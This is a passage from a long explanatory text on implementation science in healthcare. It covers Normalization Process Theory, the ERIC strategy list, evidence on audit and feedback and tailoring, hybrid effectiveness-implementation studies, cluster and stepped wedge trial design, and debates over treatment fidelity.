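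The figures on cognitive participation conflict. Most respondents wanted a role in the change, and 84 per cent said that their colleagues took collective responsibility for it. But only 904 of the 1,524 staff with access to the system had logged in by the end of the survey period, and fewer than a third of those who had logged in answered the survey. The survey probably over-represents people who were already committed to the change.

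Problems are easier to see in collective action. Thirty per cent of respondents expected the guide to make their overall workload harder to manage, while 17 per cent expected it to make it easier. Nearly half reported little discussion of which existing tasks to drop. Later, staff recorded the state of the cervix in every birth examined, but made only about 40 per cent of the expected entries on contractions in the first stage of labour. They recorded the woman's pulse in 27 per cent of births.

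The missing entries could reflect reflexive monitoring, in which staff appraise a tool and fit it to their work. Completion of the whole record fell from 71.9 per cent at three months to 69.4 per cent at nine, while the new sections stayed at about 83 per cent. Sjöberg and colleagues suggest that some wards may have decided to note certain items elsewhere, though they call this speculation. A ward that discussed the record and agreed to keep the pulse in another chart would have been doing reflexive monitoring, but midwives who each gave up separately would not. The records look the same in both cases, so someone would have to ask the staff which happened.

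### Two ideas of failure

In Weiner's theory, implementation fails when early use is patchy or poor, which happens because the team lacked resolve or confidence from the start. The remedy is to build both before the launch, or to delay it.

In Normalization Process Theory, a practice fails if it never becomes routine, even if the team was enthusiastic at the start. People may believe in a new system but abandon it because it takes too long on a busy shift, or keep using it as an extra chore alongside the old one. Teams can address these problems by continuing to adjust how they work. A hesitant team can succeed if it works out the system's purpose by using it.

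### Is it only useful in hindsight?

Critics object that researchers mostly apply Normalization Process Theory after the outcome is known. An analyst who knows that a telehealth system failed can nearly always find someone who misunderstood it and call that a lack of coherence. If the system had succeeded, the same interviews might have provided examples of staff making sense of it.

Normalisation Process Theory can be applied before a practice becomes routine as well as in hindsight. *Validation of the German Normalisation Process Theory Measure G-NoMAD* notes that researchers can use the theory's constructs to study whether a practice could become part of daily work. *‘Massive potential’ or ‘safety risk’?*, a study of health workers' views on telehealth for older people, uses them to draw lessons for making telehealth routine. Teams can use the NoMAD questionnaire, which is based on the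 theory, early and repeatedly.

These replies show that teams can use the theory in advance, but not that its forecasts are right. To test the forecasts, researchers would have to record NoMAD scores early in a rollout, predict from them which sites will still be using the practice a year later, and then check how many predictions were correct.

The claim that all four constructs are necessary could be refuted. If staff filled in a compulsory form for years without seeing its point, the practice would be routine without coherence. Supporters could answer that the form is enforced and not normalised, but before looking at the case they would need to say how to tell the two apart.

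## Which strategies change practice, and can they be matched to barriers?

Once a hospital knows why its staff skip the alcohol rub, it has to choose a strategy to change that. Researchers have tested training, reminders, feedback and many other strategies, but for a long time they had no agreed names for them. Two teams might use "coaching" for different activities, or call the same activity by different names, which makes it hard to combine the results of their trials.

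### Seventy-three strategies

A group of American researchers set up the Expert Recommendations for Implementing Change (ERIC) project to agree on common terms for implementation strategies. They started with 68 strategies that Byron Powell and colleagues had collected from the health literature in 2012. A panel of 71 experts then revised the list in three rounds (Powell, Waltz and colleagues, 2015, *A refined compilation of implementation strategies*).

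In the first round, 57 panel members commented online on every name and definition, and in the second, 43 responded to a summary of those comments. Forty joined a web conference to vote on the 21 definitions still in dispute and on five proposed additions. Panel members could approve more than one version of a definition. A version won outright if at least 60 per cent approved it and no other version got more votes. The organisers found no research on where to set the threshold, so they used the US Senate's threshold for ending debate. The panel reworded 17 of the 21 disputed definitions and accepted all five additions, which brought the list to 73.

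The experts also sorted the strategies into groups that made sense to them. Waltz, Powell and colleagues (2015) derived nine clusters from exercises like this in *Use of concept mapping to characterize relationships among implementation strategies*.

| Cluster | Example | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and adjustment | Audit and feedback | Measuring clinicians' performance and showing them the results |
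| Interactive assistance | Facilitation | Helping staff solve problems as they arise |
| Adapting to the setting | Promote adaptability | Working out which parts of the innovation can change and which must stay |
| Relationships | Identify and prepare champions | Finding people who will push the change through |
| Training and education | Educational outreach visits | Sending a trained person to teach clinicians at their workplace |
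| Support for clinicians | Reminders | Prompting clinicians at the right moment |
| Engaging patients | Prepare patients to be active | Encouraging patients to ask about recommended care |
| Finance | Alter incentives | Rewarding staff or organisations for using the innovation |
| Infrastructure | Change accreditation requirements | Making use of the innovation a condition of accreditation |

A strategy's inclusion in ERIC does not show that it works, because the panel did not consider the evidence for each strategy. The list also reflects the panel's background. Ninety-seven per cent of the experts worked in the United States, nearly two-thirds had some tie to the VA, and strategies such as "make billing easier" assume a health system that bills for each service. The entries also vary in scope, from a reminder, which is a single action, to facilitation, which can draw on many of the other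 72 strategies. Powell and colleagues advise teams to choose from the list rather than treat it as a checklist.

### Describing a strategy so that others can repeat it

Strategies that share a name can still differ in many ways. Proctor, Powell and McMillen (2013), in *Implementation strategies*, cite a calculation that varying just five features of audit and feedback produces 288 versions. They therefore ask researchers to name and define each strategy, then specify it on seven dimensions. The table gives their specification of clinical supervision.

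| Dimension | Clinical supervision |
|---|---|
| Actor | A clinician who is expert in the treatment and whom its developer recommends |
| Action | Telephones to answer questions, review cases, make suggestions and encourage |
| Target | Newly trained clinicians: their knowledge, their skills, their optimism about the treatment and their ability to recall its details without prompts |
| Timing | Starts within a week of the end of training |
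| Dose | 15 minutes a week for 12 weeks, with further sessions at 20 and 36 weeks |
| Implementation outcome | Uptake, penetration among eligible patients, and fidelity |
| Justification | Research suggesting that coaching after training matters more than the type or quality of the training |

A clinic manager can work out from this information that the first 12 weeks will take three hours of an expert's time per clinician.

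Researchers often leave out this information. The review *Implementation strategies to improve statin utilization in individuals with hypercholesterolemia* checked the descriptions of 258 strategies against the seven dimensions. Nearly all stated who did what, but only 59 per cent gave the timing and 52 per cent the dose. Nine per cent identified the implementation outcome the strategy was meant to affect. Six per cent justified the choice of strategy, although the reviewers counted only justifications that cited an implementation framework or guidance.

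The missing dimensions matter because one label can cover quite different work. All six trials in *Cross‐Cutting Implementation Strategies to Integrate Hypertension Care Into HIV Care in Africa* used audit and feedback. In Botswana, senior study staff reviewed data with clinic managers every week. In Mozambique, the research team did this at first, then handed it to a district supervisor. The Mozambique arrangement is a better test of whether a health service could keep it going without researchers.

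### How much do the common strategies achieve?

Researchers have tested audit and feedback more thoroughly than most strategies. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has reviewed it several times. The 2012 review, *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues), examined 140 trials and found a median gain of 4.3 percentage points in how often clinicians followed the desired practice.

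The 2025 update of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (Ivers et al.) covers 292 trials published up to June 2020. Across 558 measured practices, the median gain over a control group was 2.7 points. The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6, so about a quarter showed no gain or a loss. The mean gain was 6.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) in an analysis that gave larger trials more weight and allowed for some trials supplying several results. The median describes a typical result, while the mean is the better estimate of the average effect, which some large gains pull upwards. More than half of the trial arms also included education for clinicians, so feedback may not account for all of the gain.

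Feedback seems to work better when clinicians see their own results rather than their team's, when it compares them with top performers, when it comes with a specific plan, and when their performance was poor to begin with. Contrary to what Ivers's team expected, repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. These findings come from comparisons between trials, which may have differed in other ways. Trials that tested versions of feedback against each other offer firmer support for comparing clinicians with their peers and for helping them identify and act on the most important clinical problems.

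Other common strategies produce gains of about the same size. *Achieving change in primary care* (2015), which summarises 91 earlier reviews, reports that audit and feedback, educational meetings, educational outreach and reminders each improved practice by 2 to 9 per cent when used alone. In the feedback trials, effects were larger when a local champion whom the recipient already knew was involved. This offers some support for using opinion leaders, the respected colleagues who seemed to influence doctors in the tetracycline study. However, this is also a comparison between trials, and it does not show what a champion achieves without performance data to deliver.

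A gain of a few percentage points can save lives across a health service and still be too small for a doctor to notice. Suppose that 10,000 patients in a region should get a certain drug and 55 per cent do, close to the overall rate McGlynn found. A gain of 2.7 points would put 270 more patients on the drug and a gain of 6.2 points would put 620 more on it, closing between 6 and 14 per cent of the gap. If the drug saves one life for every 50 patients who take it, that would prevent roughly 5 to 12 deaths. But a doctor with 30 of these patients would have only one or two more on the drug. She may not notice the difference and conclude that the feedback is a waste of time. Whether the service should pay for the feedback depends on its cost, the implementation outcome that researchers measure least.

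Combining strategies might make up for the small effect of each, but the evidence is mixed. Feedback had larger effects in trials that added more strategies to it, but the 2015 summary found inconsistent results for combinations aimed at professionals. Ashcraft, Goodrich and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of experimentally tested implementation strategies*, found 129 studies from 2010 to 2022 that met their standards of rigour. The studies tested an average of nearly seven ERIC strategies each, most often educational materials, educational meetings, and audit and feedback. Nineteen strategies appeared often and were associated with significantly better outcomes, while many others had too few tests to judge. When a study introduces seven strategies together and care improves, it is unclear which of them helped. Educational materials may appear among the successful strategies mainly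 because they are so widely used.

### Can experts match strategies to barriers?

A hospital cannot tell from averages which strategy suits its own problem. The Behaviour Change Wheel is one way to choose a remedy for individual behaviour based on a diagnosis. For organisations, Waltz, Powell and colleagues tried to match the barriers in CFIR to the strategies in ERIC in *Choosing implementation strategies to address contextual barriers* (2019).

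The researchers invited 435 people who knew CFIR or worked in implementation, and 169 responded, most of whom described themselves as implementation experts. Each respondent saw randomly chosen barriers, described in a sentence or so, such as "Stakeholders perceive that the implementation of the innovation takes a backseat". For every barrier they accepted, they chose and ranked up to seven of the 73 strategies. The study covered the 39 constructs in the 2009 version of CFIR, and an average of 26 people answered for each construct.

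Respondents disagreed widely, together naming an average of 47 different strategies for each barrier. Of the 2,847 possible pairs of barrier and strategy, 1,832 (64 per cent) had at least one endorsement. For 21 of the 39 barriers, at least one strategy had the support of half or more of the respondents.

Even the agreement is less useful than it sounds, because many of the popular answers just reverse the barrier. Of the respondents, 73 per cent recommended writing a plan if the rollout had no proper one, 71 per cent recommended changing the incentives if staff had none, and 57 per cent recommended building on existing networks if the organisation's were poor. Respondents agreed less on problems without an obvious opposite. Four of the ten constructs that separated the successful MOVE! sites from the failing ones had no majority answer: relative advantage, tension for change, relative priority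 and leadership engagement. The experts therefore give little help to a manager whose senior colleagues have lost interest in a programme, although this is one of the problems most likely to make it fail.

The short descriptions probably caused much of the disagreement. They named the barrier but not its cause, so respondents had to imagine one. An organisation may lack incentives because it has no money, or because managers think the innovation is unimportant, and a remedy for one cause will not work for the other. Several strategies might also work equally well, in which case disagreement would do no harm. But respondents chose strategies more for their relevance to the barrier than for the evidence behind them. Of the 122 who explained their reasoning, 85 per cent said relevance had been extremely influential, and 25 per cent said the same of evidence.

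Waltz and colleagues used the answers to build the CFIR-ERIC matching tool, a spreadsheet in which a team enters its barriers and gets a ranked list of strategies. The score for each strategy is a sum:

score = total, over the team's barriers, of the percentage of experts who chose the strategy for that barrier

As an example, they entered the seven barriers linked to poor results in the VA's telephone coaching programme. "Identify and prepare champions" came first with a score of 248, the sum of 27, 17, 21, 25, 31, 64 and 63 per cent.

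Adding up each strategy's percentages favours strategies with moderate support for many barriers over those with strong support for one. "Conduct local consensus discussions" scored 164 without majority support for any of the seven barriers. "Alter incentive/allowance structures" scored 135, although 71 per cent of experts chose it for the lack of incentives. A team working down the list would therefore try consensus discussions before changing incentives, even if a lack of incentives were its main obstacle. The sum also counts every barrier equally, however serious. Waltz and colleagues tell users to look separately at strategies with majority support, and to use the tool with caution.

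The list is also long. All 73 strategies got at least one vote for the seven coaching barriers. *Use of a multi-phased approach to identify and address facilitators and barriers*, a study of a genetic screening programme, reports entering five barriers and getting 43 strategies back. Using many strategies can be reasonable. Waltz and colleagues cite a study of hepatitis C care in which 80 VA sites reported using 25 strategies on average, and the sites that used more started more patients on the new treatment. But better-staffed sites could probably do more of both, so the finding is a poor reason to adopt 43 strategies.

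### Does tailoring work?

Tailoring means identifying barriers in advance and choosing strategies to address them. Cochrane's *Do strategies that address specific problems in healthcare improve professional practice* gives the example of nurses who find a guideline too long to use in short appointments. A tailored strategy might give them a one-page visual summary or electronic prompts, while an untailored one would send them the whole guideline.

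Cochrane reviewers have asked whether tailoring helps for more than a decade, and their answer has hardly changed. Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, found 32 studies and pooled 15 of them. The odds of following the recommended practice were 1.56 times as high with tailoring as without it. An earlier edition of the review had put the ratio at 1.54, from 12 studies. In the February 2026 update, McHugh, Riordan and colleagues found 79 trials:

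| Tailored strategy compared with | Trials pooled | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| An untailored strategy | 23 | 1.49 (1.26 to 1.75) |
| No strategy | 24 | 1.34 (1.17 to 1.53) |

An odds ratio of 1.49 would raise the share of clinicians following a guideline from 50 to about 60 per cent. The actual gain is probably smaller, because the audit and feedback review found a nearly identical ratio, 1.47, and an average gain of 6.2 percentage points. McHugh's team calls the improvement slight and rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

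The two rows are also hard to reconcile. If untailored strategies do some good, tailored ones should have a larger advantage over doing nothing than over untailored strategies, but the results show the opposite. The confidence intervals overlap and the rows come from different trials, so chance or differences between the trials could explain this. The review does not cleanly measure what tailoring adds. The tailored programmes consisted mostly of educational materials, meetings and feedback, which a team would probably have used without studying the barriers.

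A European project examined the method more closely in five trials, which Wensing (2017) introduces in *The Tailored Implementation in Chronic Diseases (TICD) project*. Each trial identified the barriers in a different health system, matched strategies to them, and tested the resulting programme. According to the project's protocol, *Tailored implementation for chronic diseases (TICD)*, the trials covered heart and circulatory disease in the Netherlands, obesity in England, depression in Norway, chronic lung disease in Poland, and patients with several illnesses in Germany.

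The programmes had little effect on their main outcomes. *Impact of a tailored program on the implementation of evidence-based recommendations* reports the German trial, which tested a tailored programme to get GPs to follow three recommendations for patients taking many medicines. The researchers randomised whole groups of GPs who met regularly to review their work, and scored them on ten indicators before the programme and nine months later. Scores rose by about four points more in the groups with the programme, but this difference could be due to chance.

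A weak result like this could mean that the researchers picked the wrong barriers, that they picked the right barriers but the wrong strategies, or that the GPs didn't use what they were offered. University College Cork, where McHugh works, says in *International Collaboration Publishes Updated Cochrane Review on Tailored Interventions* (2026) that the best ways to identify barriers and match them to strategies remain uncertain.

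### Stating how a strategy is supposed to work

Lewis, Klasnja and colleagues (2018) argue in *From Classification to Causality* that researchers should go beyond classifying strategies and explain how each one is supposed to work. They ask researchers to specify the strategy, link it to a mechanism (the process through which it has its effect), identify the outcomes that should change early and late, and list the conditions on which the effect depends. Some of these conditions are preconditions, which must hold for the mechanism to operate, and others are moderators, which strengthen or weaken it.

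*Facing Dementia in Primary Care*, a study of a project to improve dementia diagnosis by GPs, supplies material for a worked example. Many of the GPs had not known that their practices recorded fewer cases of dementia than one would expect among their patients. The project sent each practice a report comparing the two numbers. Written out as a causal chain, with a check for each link, the strategy looks like this:

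| Link | In this case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | GPs do not know that they are missing cases | Ask them to estimate the shortfall before they see the report |
| Strategy | A report comparing recorded with expected cases | Record which GPs received and read it |
| Mechanism | GPs become aware of the shortfall and want to reduce it | Ask them again afterwards |
| Early outcome | GPs assess more patients with memory problems | Count the assessments |
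| Later outcome | More patients with dementia have a diagnosis | Compare diagnoses with those in practices that got no report |

The strategy can work only if GPs trust the expected figure. Its effect probably also depends on the waiting time at the local memory clinic, because a GP who knows that patients will wait a year may be slower to refer them.

The GPs reported that the comparison had made them more aware of the problem, which supports the first three links. The study was not designed to show whether they then diagnosed more patients. If a trial measured only diagnoses and the number did not rise, the researchers would not know why. Measuring every link would let them see which one failed. GPs whose awareness stayed the same may not have read the report or believed it. If awareness rose but assessments did not, the GPs may lack time or confidence, and more feedback would not help.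 If assessments rose but diagnoses did not, the cause could be the memory clinic, or the expected figure may have been too high for that practice.

The chain also shows why Waltz's experts could not agree. "GPs diagnose too few cases of dementia" would be a fair description of a barrier, but feedback is a sensible remedy only if GPs do not know about the shortfall. If they already know but have no time to act on it, they learn nothing from a feedback report.

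Measuring the links does not prove that one causes the next. Researchers can randomly assign which practices receive the report, but not which GPs become more aware. The GPs whose awareness rose most may be the keenest, who would have diagnosed more patients anyway. A stronger test would randomly assign practices to two versions of the report, one with the comparison and one with only general facts about dementia, and see whether awareness and diagnoses both differ.

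Such tests are rare. *Enhancing the Impact of Implementation Strategies in Healthcare*, a research agenda for the field, says that researchers seldom mention mechanisms and test them even less often. Kim and Lewis (2026), in *Matters arising*, describe how the field first asked what went wrong, then what to do about it, and only recently how particular strategies work and under what circumstances. This last question matters partly because nobody will ever run trials of all 2,847 pairs of barrier and strategy in Waltz's study. If reminders, checklists and posters all work by bringing a forgotten step to mind, a trial that confirmed this for one of them would be some evidence about the others. It would also be a reason not to use any of them on staff who remember the step and have decided against it.

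## How can a treatment and its rollout be tested in one study?

Researchers who test implementation strategies usually assume that the treatment works. In a trial of feedback to GPs, they typically count how many GPs follow the recommended practice but do not check whether patients get better. Researchers who test treatments tend to assume that clinics will find a way to deliver whatever works. This division of labour is partly why nobody can say whether Ontario's hospitals failed to use the surgical checklist properly or used it properly and gained nothing.

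Researchers traditionally study a treatment in three steps, as Bernet, Willens and Bauer (2013) describe in *Effectiveness-implementation hybrid designs*. An efficacy trial tests whether the treatment can work under controlled conditions. An effectiveness trial then tests whether it still works in ordinary clinics. Finally, researchers study how to get clinics to use it. Curran, Bauer and colleagues (2012), in *Effectiveness-implementation Hybrid Designs*, blamed this sequence for part of the delay between discovery and routine use. A team running an effectiveness trial may hear every week why nurses skip sessions, but if it does not record the reasons, another team has to rediscover them years later.

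Curran and colleagues also thought the sequence could make treatments look worse than they are. Researchers often run effectiveness trials with little support for delivery and no attempt to overcome the barriers that staff meet. A trial that included a realistic implementation strategy would give a fairer estimate of what patients could expect. Curran's group therefore proposed hybrid studies, designed from the start to assess both the treatment and its implementation.

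### Three types

Curran and colleagues divided hybrids by which question comes first.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary question | Does the treatment work in this setting, for these patients? | Does the treatment work, and does the strategy show promise in getting it used? | Which strategy works better in getting the treatment used? |
| Secondary question | What would hinder or help wider use? | Usually none, as both questions are primary | Are patients' results acceptable? |
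| Whom researchers randomise | Patients or clinical units | Patients or units for the treatment; staff, clinics or health systems for the strategy, if they randomise it at all | Staff, clinics or health systems |
| Main outcomes | Symptoms and functioning, possibly cost | Symptoms and functioning; adoption and fidelity | Adoption and fidelity |
| Sample | Patients, with few exclusions, and some staff and managers | Patients, with few exclusions, and clinics, often favourable ones | Clinics, favourable or varied, and all or some of their patients |

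In a type 2 study, researchers can test the treatment and the strategy separately by randomising both. The Healthy Bones study, which aimed to prevent fractures, tested education for patients and education for their doctors. Some patient-doctor pairs got both, some got one and some got neither, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. This was feasible partly because both interventions were simple.

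The choice of hybrid type depends mainly on the existing evidence. *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies* (Curran, Landes and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking how strong the evidence for the treatment is, how much the treatment must change for the new setting, how much is known about the barriers, and whether strategies are ready to test. Weak or mixed evidence points to type 1, or to type 2 if researchers already understand the barriers. Strong evidence and little need for change point to type 3. If nobody has established that the treatment is safe, even type 1 may be premature. A highly effective vaccine with strong evidence in many populations needs no hybrid, because the only open question is how to get people vaccinated.

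### An anxiety trial with interviews attached

The Coordinated Anxiety Learning and Management (CALM) study, a type 1 hybrid, tested collaborative care for anxiety disorders. In collaborative care, a specialist works with the patient's primary care doctor. Peter Roy-Byrne and colleagues reported in 2010 randomising 1,004 patients at 17 American clinics to collaborative care or usual care. After a year, 64 per cent of those in collaborative care had responded to treatment, compared with 45 per cent in usual care.

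This effectiveness trial was a hybrid because the team also interviewed people involved in the programme. They asked what had hindered or helped delivery, what would hinder or help clinics in keeping the programme after the study, and what changes would make it easier to adopt and sustain. The implementation part of a type 1 study can be small. In a VA trial of rewards for clean drug and alcohol tests, the researchers randomised 330 veterans and gathered views from 25 patients, 26 providers and three managers.

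Curran and colleagues call type 1 low-risk because the interviews are added to a normal trial and leave the randomised comparison intact. But the interviews record what people think would happen in ordinary use, so they cannot show how many clinics would take up the programme without a research team supporting it.

### Why trials of strategies need so many clinics

To test a strategy such as a new supervision system, researchers usually have to randomise whole clinics. If they gave the system to half the clinicians in one clinic, the others would work under the same supervisors and might change too. But patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, because they share staff and often a neighbourhood, so each extra patient from that clinic adds less information than a patient from a new one. The design effect measures the cost:

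design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of patients per clinic. ICC, the intracluster correlation coefficient, is the share of the total variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clinics. It is 0 if patients at the same clinic are no more alike than patients at different ones, and 1 if all patients at the same clinic have identical results. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. Researchers multiply the design effect by the number of patients they would need if they randomised individuals.

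Suppose that a trial would need 400 patients if researchers randomised them individually, and that the ICC is 0.05.

| Patients per clinic (m) | Design effect | Patients needed | Clinics needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 580 | 58 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 780 | 39 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 1,380 | 28 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 2,380 | 24 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 4,380 | 22 |

Going from 20 to 200 patients per clinic reduces the number of clinics needed by only 17, but multiplies the total number of patients by more than five. The trial needs at least 20 clinics (400 × 0.05), however many patients each one supplies. The number of clinics also depends heavily on the ICC, which researchers have to estimate in advance. With 20 patients per clinic, an ICC of 0.01 would require 24 clinics and an ICC of 0.20 would require 96.

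Type 3 studies have a tighter limit on sample size when the main outcome is measured per clinic, such as whether the clinic adopted the treatment. Each clinic then provides one observation, however many patients it has.

### ADEPT: more help for clinics that fall behind

*Adaptive Implementation of Effective Programs Trial (ADEPT)* (Kilbourne, Almirall and colleagues, 2014) sets out a trial of support to help clinics in Michigan and Colorado deliver Life Goals, a six-session treatment for people with depression or bipolar disorder. Seven randomised trials had already found that Life Goals improved patients' health, the kind of evidence that justifies a type 3 study.

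ADEPT tested an adaptive implementation strategy, which adjusts the support a clinic gets according to how the clinic is doing. Every clinic first got six months of basic support, consisting of a manual, a day's training and help on request. A clinic counted as not responding if fewer than half of its identified patients had attended at least three sessions. The researchers then randomised the non-responding clinics to one of two kinds of extra help:

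- an external facilitator, who telephoned the clinic's Life Goals provider from outside to set goals and work through problems
- the same external facilitator plus an internal one, a member of the clinic's own staff who reported to its leaders and had paid time for the work

After another six months, the researchers stopped the extra help for clinics that had responded. If a clinic had only an external facilitator and had not responded, they randomly assigned it to continue as before or to add an internal facilitator. This design is called a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), in which researchers randomise again at each point where a manager would decide what to do next. It can show whether to provide the more expensive help from the start or wait to see which clinics need it.

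The word "adaptive" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. In a SMART, the support changes according to rules the researchers set beforehand. In an adaptive trial in the statistical sense, the researchers change the trial itself as results come in, for example by dropping a group. *Enhancing outreach for persons with serious mental illness*, which reports on an earlier VA trial called Re-Engage, notes that the trial's strategies were adaptive but its design was not.

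The ADEPT team had reason for optimism from Re-Engage, where, among 88 sites that had not responded to basic support, uptake was 56 per cent at those that got an external facilitator and 28 per cent at those that did not. ADEPT's planners expected to randomise 60 clinics with 16 patients each. With an intraclass correlation (the correlation between patients at the same clinic) of 0.01, the design effect was 1.15, so those 960 patients would provide about as much statistical information as 835 randomised individually.

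The researchers ultimately randomised 43 clinics (Smith, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2020, *Comparative effectiveness of external vs blended facilitation on collaborative care model implementation*). *Cost-effectiveness of the Adaptive Implementation of Effective Programs Trial (ADEPT)* (Eisman, Hutton and colleagues, 2020) reports that 9.5 per cent of clinics caught up, or responded, with the external facilitator and 9.1 per cent with both, consistent with two clinics out of 21 and two out of 22. A rough calculation suggests that, with groups this small, the trial could reliably have detected a difference in this rate only if about half the clinics given one kind of help had responded.

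Eisman and colleagues also compared the costs and benefits of four options, including basic support alone. Starting with an external facilitator and adding an internal one only where needed was the best value, at $593 for each extra year of life in full health, far below the $100,000 that American analysts commonly accept. Providing both facilitators from the start cost more than basic support and left patients slightly worse off.

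The finding is fragile, as Eisman and colleagues acknowledge. When they varied all the inputs at once in 1,000 simulations, their preferred option was best in 30 per cent of them, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four options at random. Some of the inputs are also odd. With both facilitators, patients scored 0.372 on a health scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (perfect health) at clinics that responded, and 0.479 at clinics that did not. Success with Life Goals is unlikely to have harmed patients, so the gap probably arose because so few clinics responded. ADEPT gives only weak support for starting with cheap help and adding more, though the policy is sensible.

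### When every site will get the innovation anyway

Health authorities often plan to introduce an innovation everywhere, which leaves no clinics for a permanent control group. A stepped wedge trial therefore randomises the order in which clinics start.

| Group | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual care | Innovation | Innovation | Innovation |
| B | Usual care | Usual care | Innovation | Innovation |
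| C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Innovation |

In months 4 to 6, researchers can compare group A with groups B and C, which are still providing usual care under the same national policies and in the same flu season. They can also compare each group with itself before and after its start. This second comparison uses the data efficiently, but researchers need to adjust for time so that they don't mistake a general improvement in care for an effect of the innovation. Ontario's hospitals chose their own dates for adopting the surgical checklist. If the province had assigned the dates at random, Urbach's team could have compared hospitals with and without the checklist in the same months, and every hospital would still have received it.

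Researchers do not always take the precautions that the stepped-wedge design requires. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found ten completed analyses from 2010 to 2014, of which only six reported how the outcome changed over time. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* found that 59 of 85 reports accounted for the design effect when calculating sample size.

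Researchers also disagree about when the design is ethical. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommend it particularly where researchers expect the innovation to do more good than harm, because every site eventually gets it. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers who are already confident of the benefit have no ethical grounds for making some sites wait just to measure it. On this view, the design is justified if the rollout has to happen in phases anyway, for instance because there are too few trainers to visit every hospital at once. That seems the better rule, since drawing lots for the order then delays no site that could have started sooner.

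### Why "hybrid study" replaced "hybrid design"

By 2022, other publications had cited the original proposal more than 2,000 times, and the US National Institutes of Health was using the three types to assign grant applications to review panels. As the types became more popular, people misunderstood them, and Curran and colleagues blamed some of the confusion on their own wording. In research, "design" normally means the procedure for selecting and comparing groups, such as a randomised trial or an observational study. Because they had written about trials and called hybrids "designs", people kept asking them whether a hybrid had to be a trial.

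A hybrid study's type indicates which questions it covers and how much weight each gets, but researchers still have to choose a design to answer them. For this reason, Curran and colleagues now prefer the term "hybrid study" to "hybrid design". They ask researchers to state both the type and the design, as in "a parallel cluster randomized hybrid type 3 effectiveness-implementation study", and to explain why they did not choose a neighbouring type, since the three types are points on a continuum.

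Some hybrid studies provide little evidence about implementation, which is a more serious problem than the wording. Curran and colleagues observe that many type 1 studies do not measure common implementation outcomes such as reach and adoption. Type 2 studies seldom randomise both the treatment and the strategy. In most, researchers either randomise patients but use the same strategy everywhere, or introduce the treatment and strategy together and compare results before and after. If every clinic gets the same strategy, the study cannot show whether a different one, or none, would have worked as well. Curran and colleagues regard such a study as essentially a pilot of the strategy.

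No one has shown that hybrid studies save time. In 2012 Curran and colleagues said only that hybrids could potentially speed up the use of research, and asked others to document how much time they saved. Ten years later they still described this benefit as potential. Hybrids also need more staff, more kinds of expertise and bigger budgets than single-purpose studies, so a hybrid that lacks these may answer both of its questions poorly.

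### Rolling out something not yet shown to work

The most serious objection is that a hybrid can spread a treatment before anyone knows it helps. *Brief cognitive behavioral therapy in primary care*, a plan for a type 2 study, accepts that evaluating implementation is premature without some prior evidence for the treatment. Curran and colleagues require at least strong indirect evidence, meaning trial results from a different but related group of patients. For example, one VA study tested collaborative care for depression in HIV clinics, where it had not been trialed, because it had worked well in primary care. Curran and colleagues also require minimal risk, including the risk of displacing a treatment that already works, and they advise against hybrids supported only by expert opinion or consensus guidelines.

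Their main defence is that health systems often adopt treatments before researchers have finished testing them. The VA had ordered its facilities to combine primary care with mental health care, partly by using care managers who dealt with mental illness in general, but research supported only care managers who specialised in particular disorders. Since the rollout was going ahead anyway, a type 3 study that also collected patients' depression scores was better than leaving it unstudied.

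That argument is sound where researchers don't control the decision. But the 2012 conditions require much the same evidence about the treatment for all three types. The difference is that "implementation momentum" rises from type 1 to type 3, and it can come from lawmakers, patient groups or administrators trying to cut costs. Momentum can also build without good evidence that a treatment works, as it did for ivermectin during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2022 advice is stricter because it links type 3 to strong evidence. It still allows types 2 and 3 with incomplete evidence in a health crisis, provided that researchers weigh the possible harms.

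Patient results are also measured least thoroughly in the widest rollouts. Type 3 studies often rely on medical records or a subsample of patients, and Curran and colleagues admit that these data may be too thin to answer some questions. Better data alone would not solve the problem, because in a trial like ADEPT every clinic is offered the treatment and only the support differs. If patients in both groups improve equally, the researchers cannot tell whether the treatment helped or the patients would have recovered anyway. A team with serious doubts about a treatment needs some patients or sites without it, at least for a time, which a type 1 study or a stepped wedge can provide. The team should also decide beforehand what patient results would halt the rollout, which Curran and colleagues do not include in their list of conditions.

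## Must a method be copied exactly, and what makes it last?

Clinics that adopt a proven treatment seldom have the same staff, time or patients as the trials that tested it. Many shorten the treatment, have different staff deliver it or leave out parts that patients dislike. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have argued over whether such changes ruin a treatment or make it usable.

### The case for copying and the case for change

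The case for copying a method exactly rests on studies in which faithful delivery was associated with better results. Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, cite two studies of schemes that help people with mental illness find jobs. Clients in both did worst where staff delivered the scheme poorly. In a study of training for parents, parenting improved much more when trainers kept closely to the programme. These comparisons are suggestive, but a well-run team may follow the manual and get good results for other reasons.

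Supporters of exact copying expect a method to lose benefit in two ways. In "program drift", the benefit shrinks as practitioners depart from the manual. In "voltage drop", it shrinks as a treatment moves from controlled trials into ordinary clinics and then into wide use. Ontario's disappointing results with the surgical checklist look like a voltage drop.

Chambers, Glasgow and Stange (2013), in *The dynamic sustainability framework*, reject both ideas. They argue that trials cover too narrow a range of patients and settings for anyone to perfect a treatment before clinics use it, and that nobody has shown that following a trial protocol exactly gives the best results elsewhere. Researchers who expect a voltage drop also tend to accept it, and so miss chances to improve the treatment. Their example of the approach they oppose is COMMIT, an American stop-smoking project in which experts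 designed the programme and then gave local staff a manual of several hundred pages.

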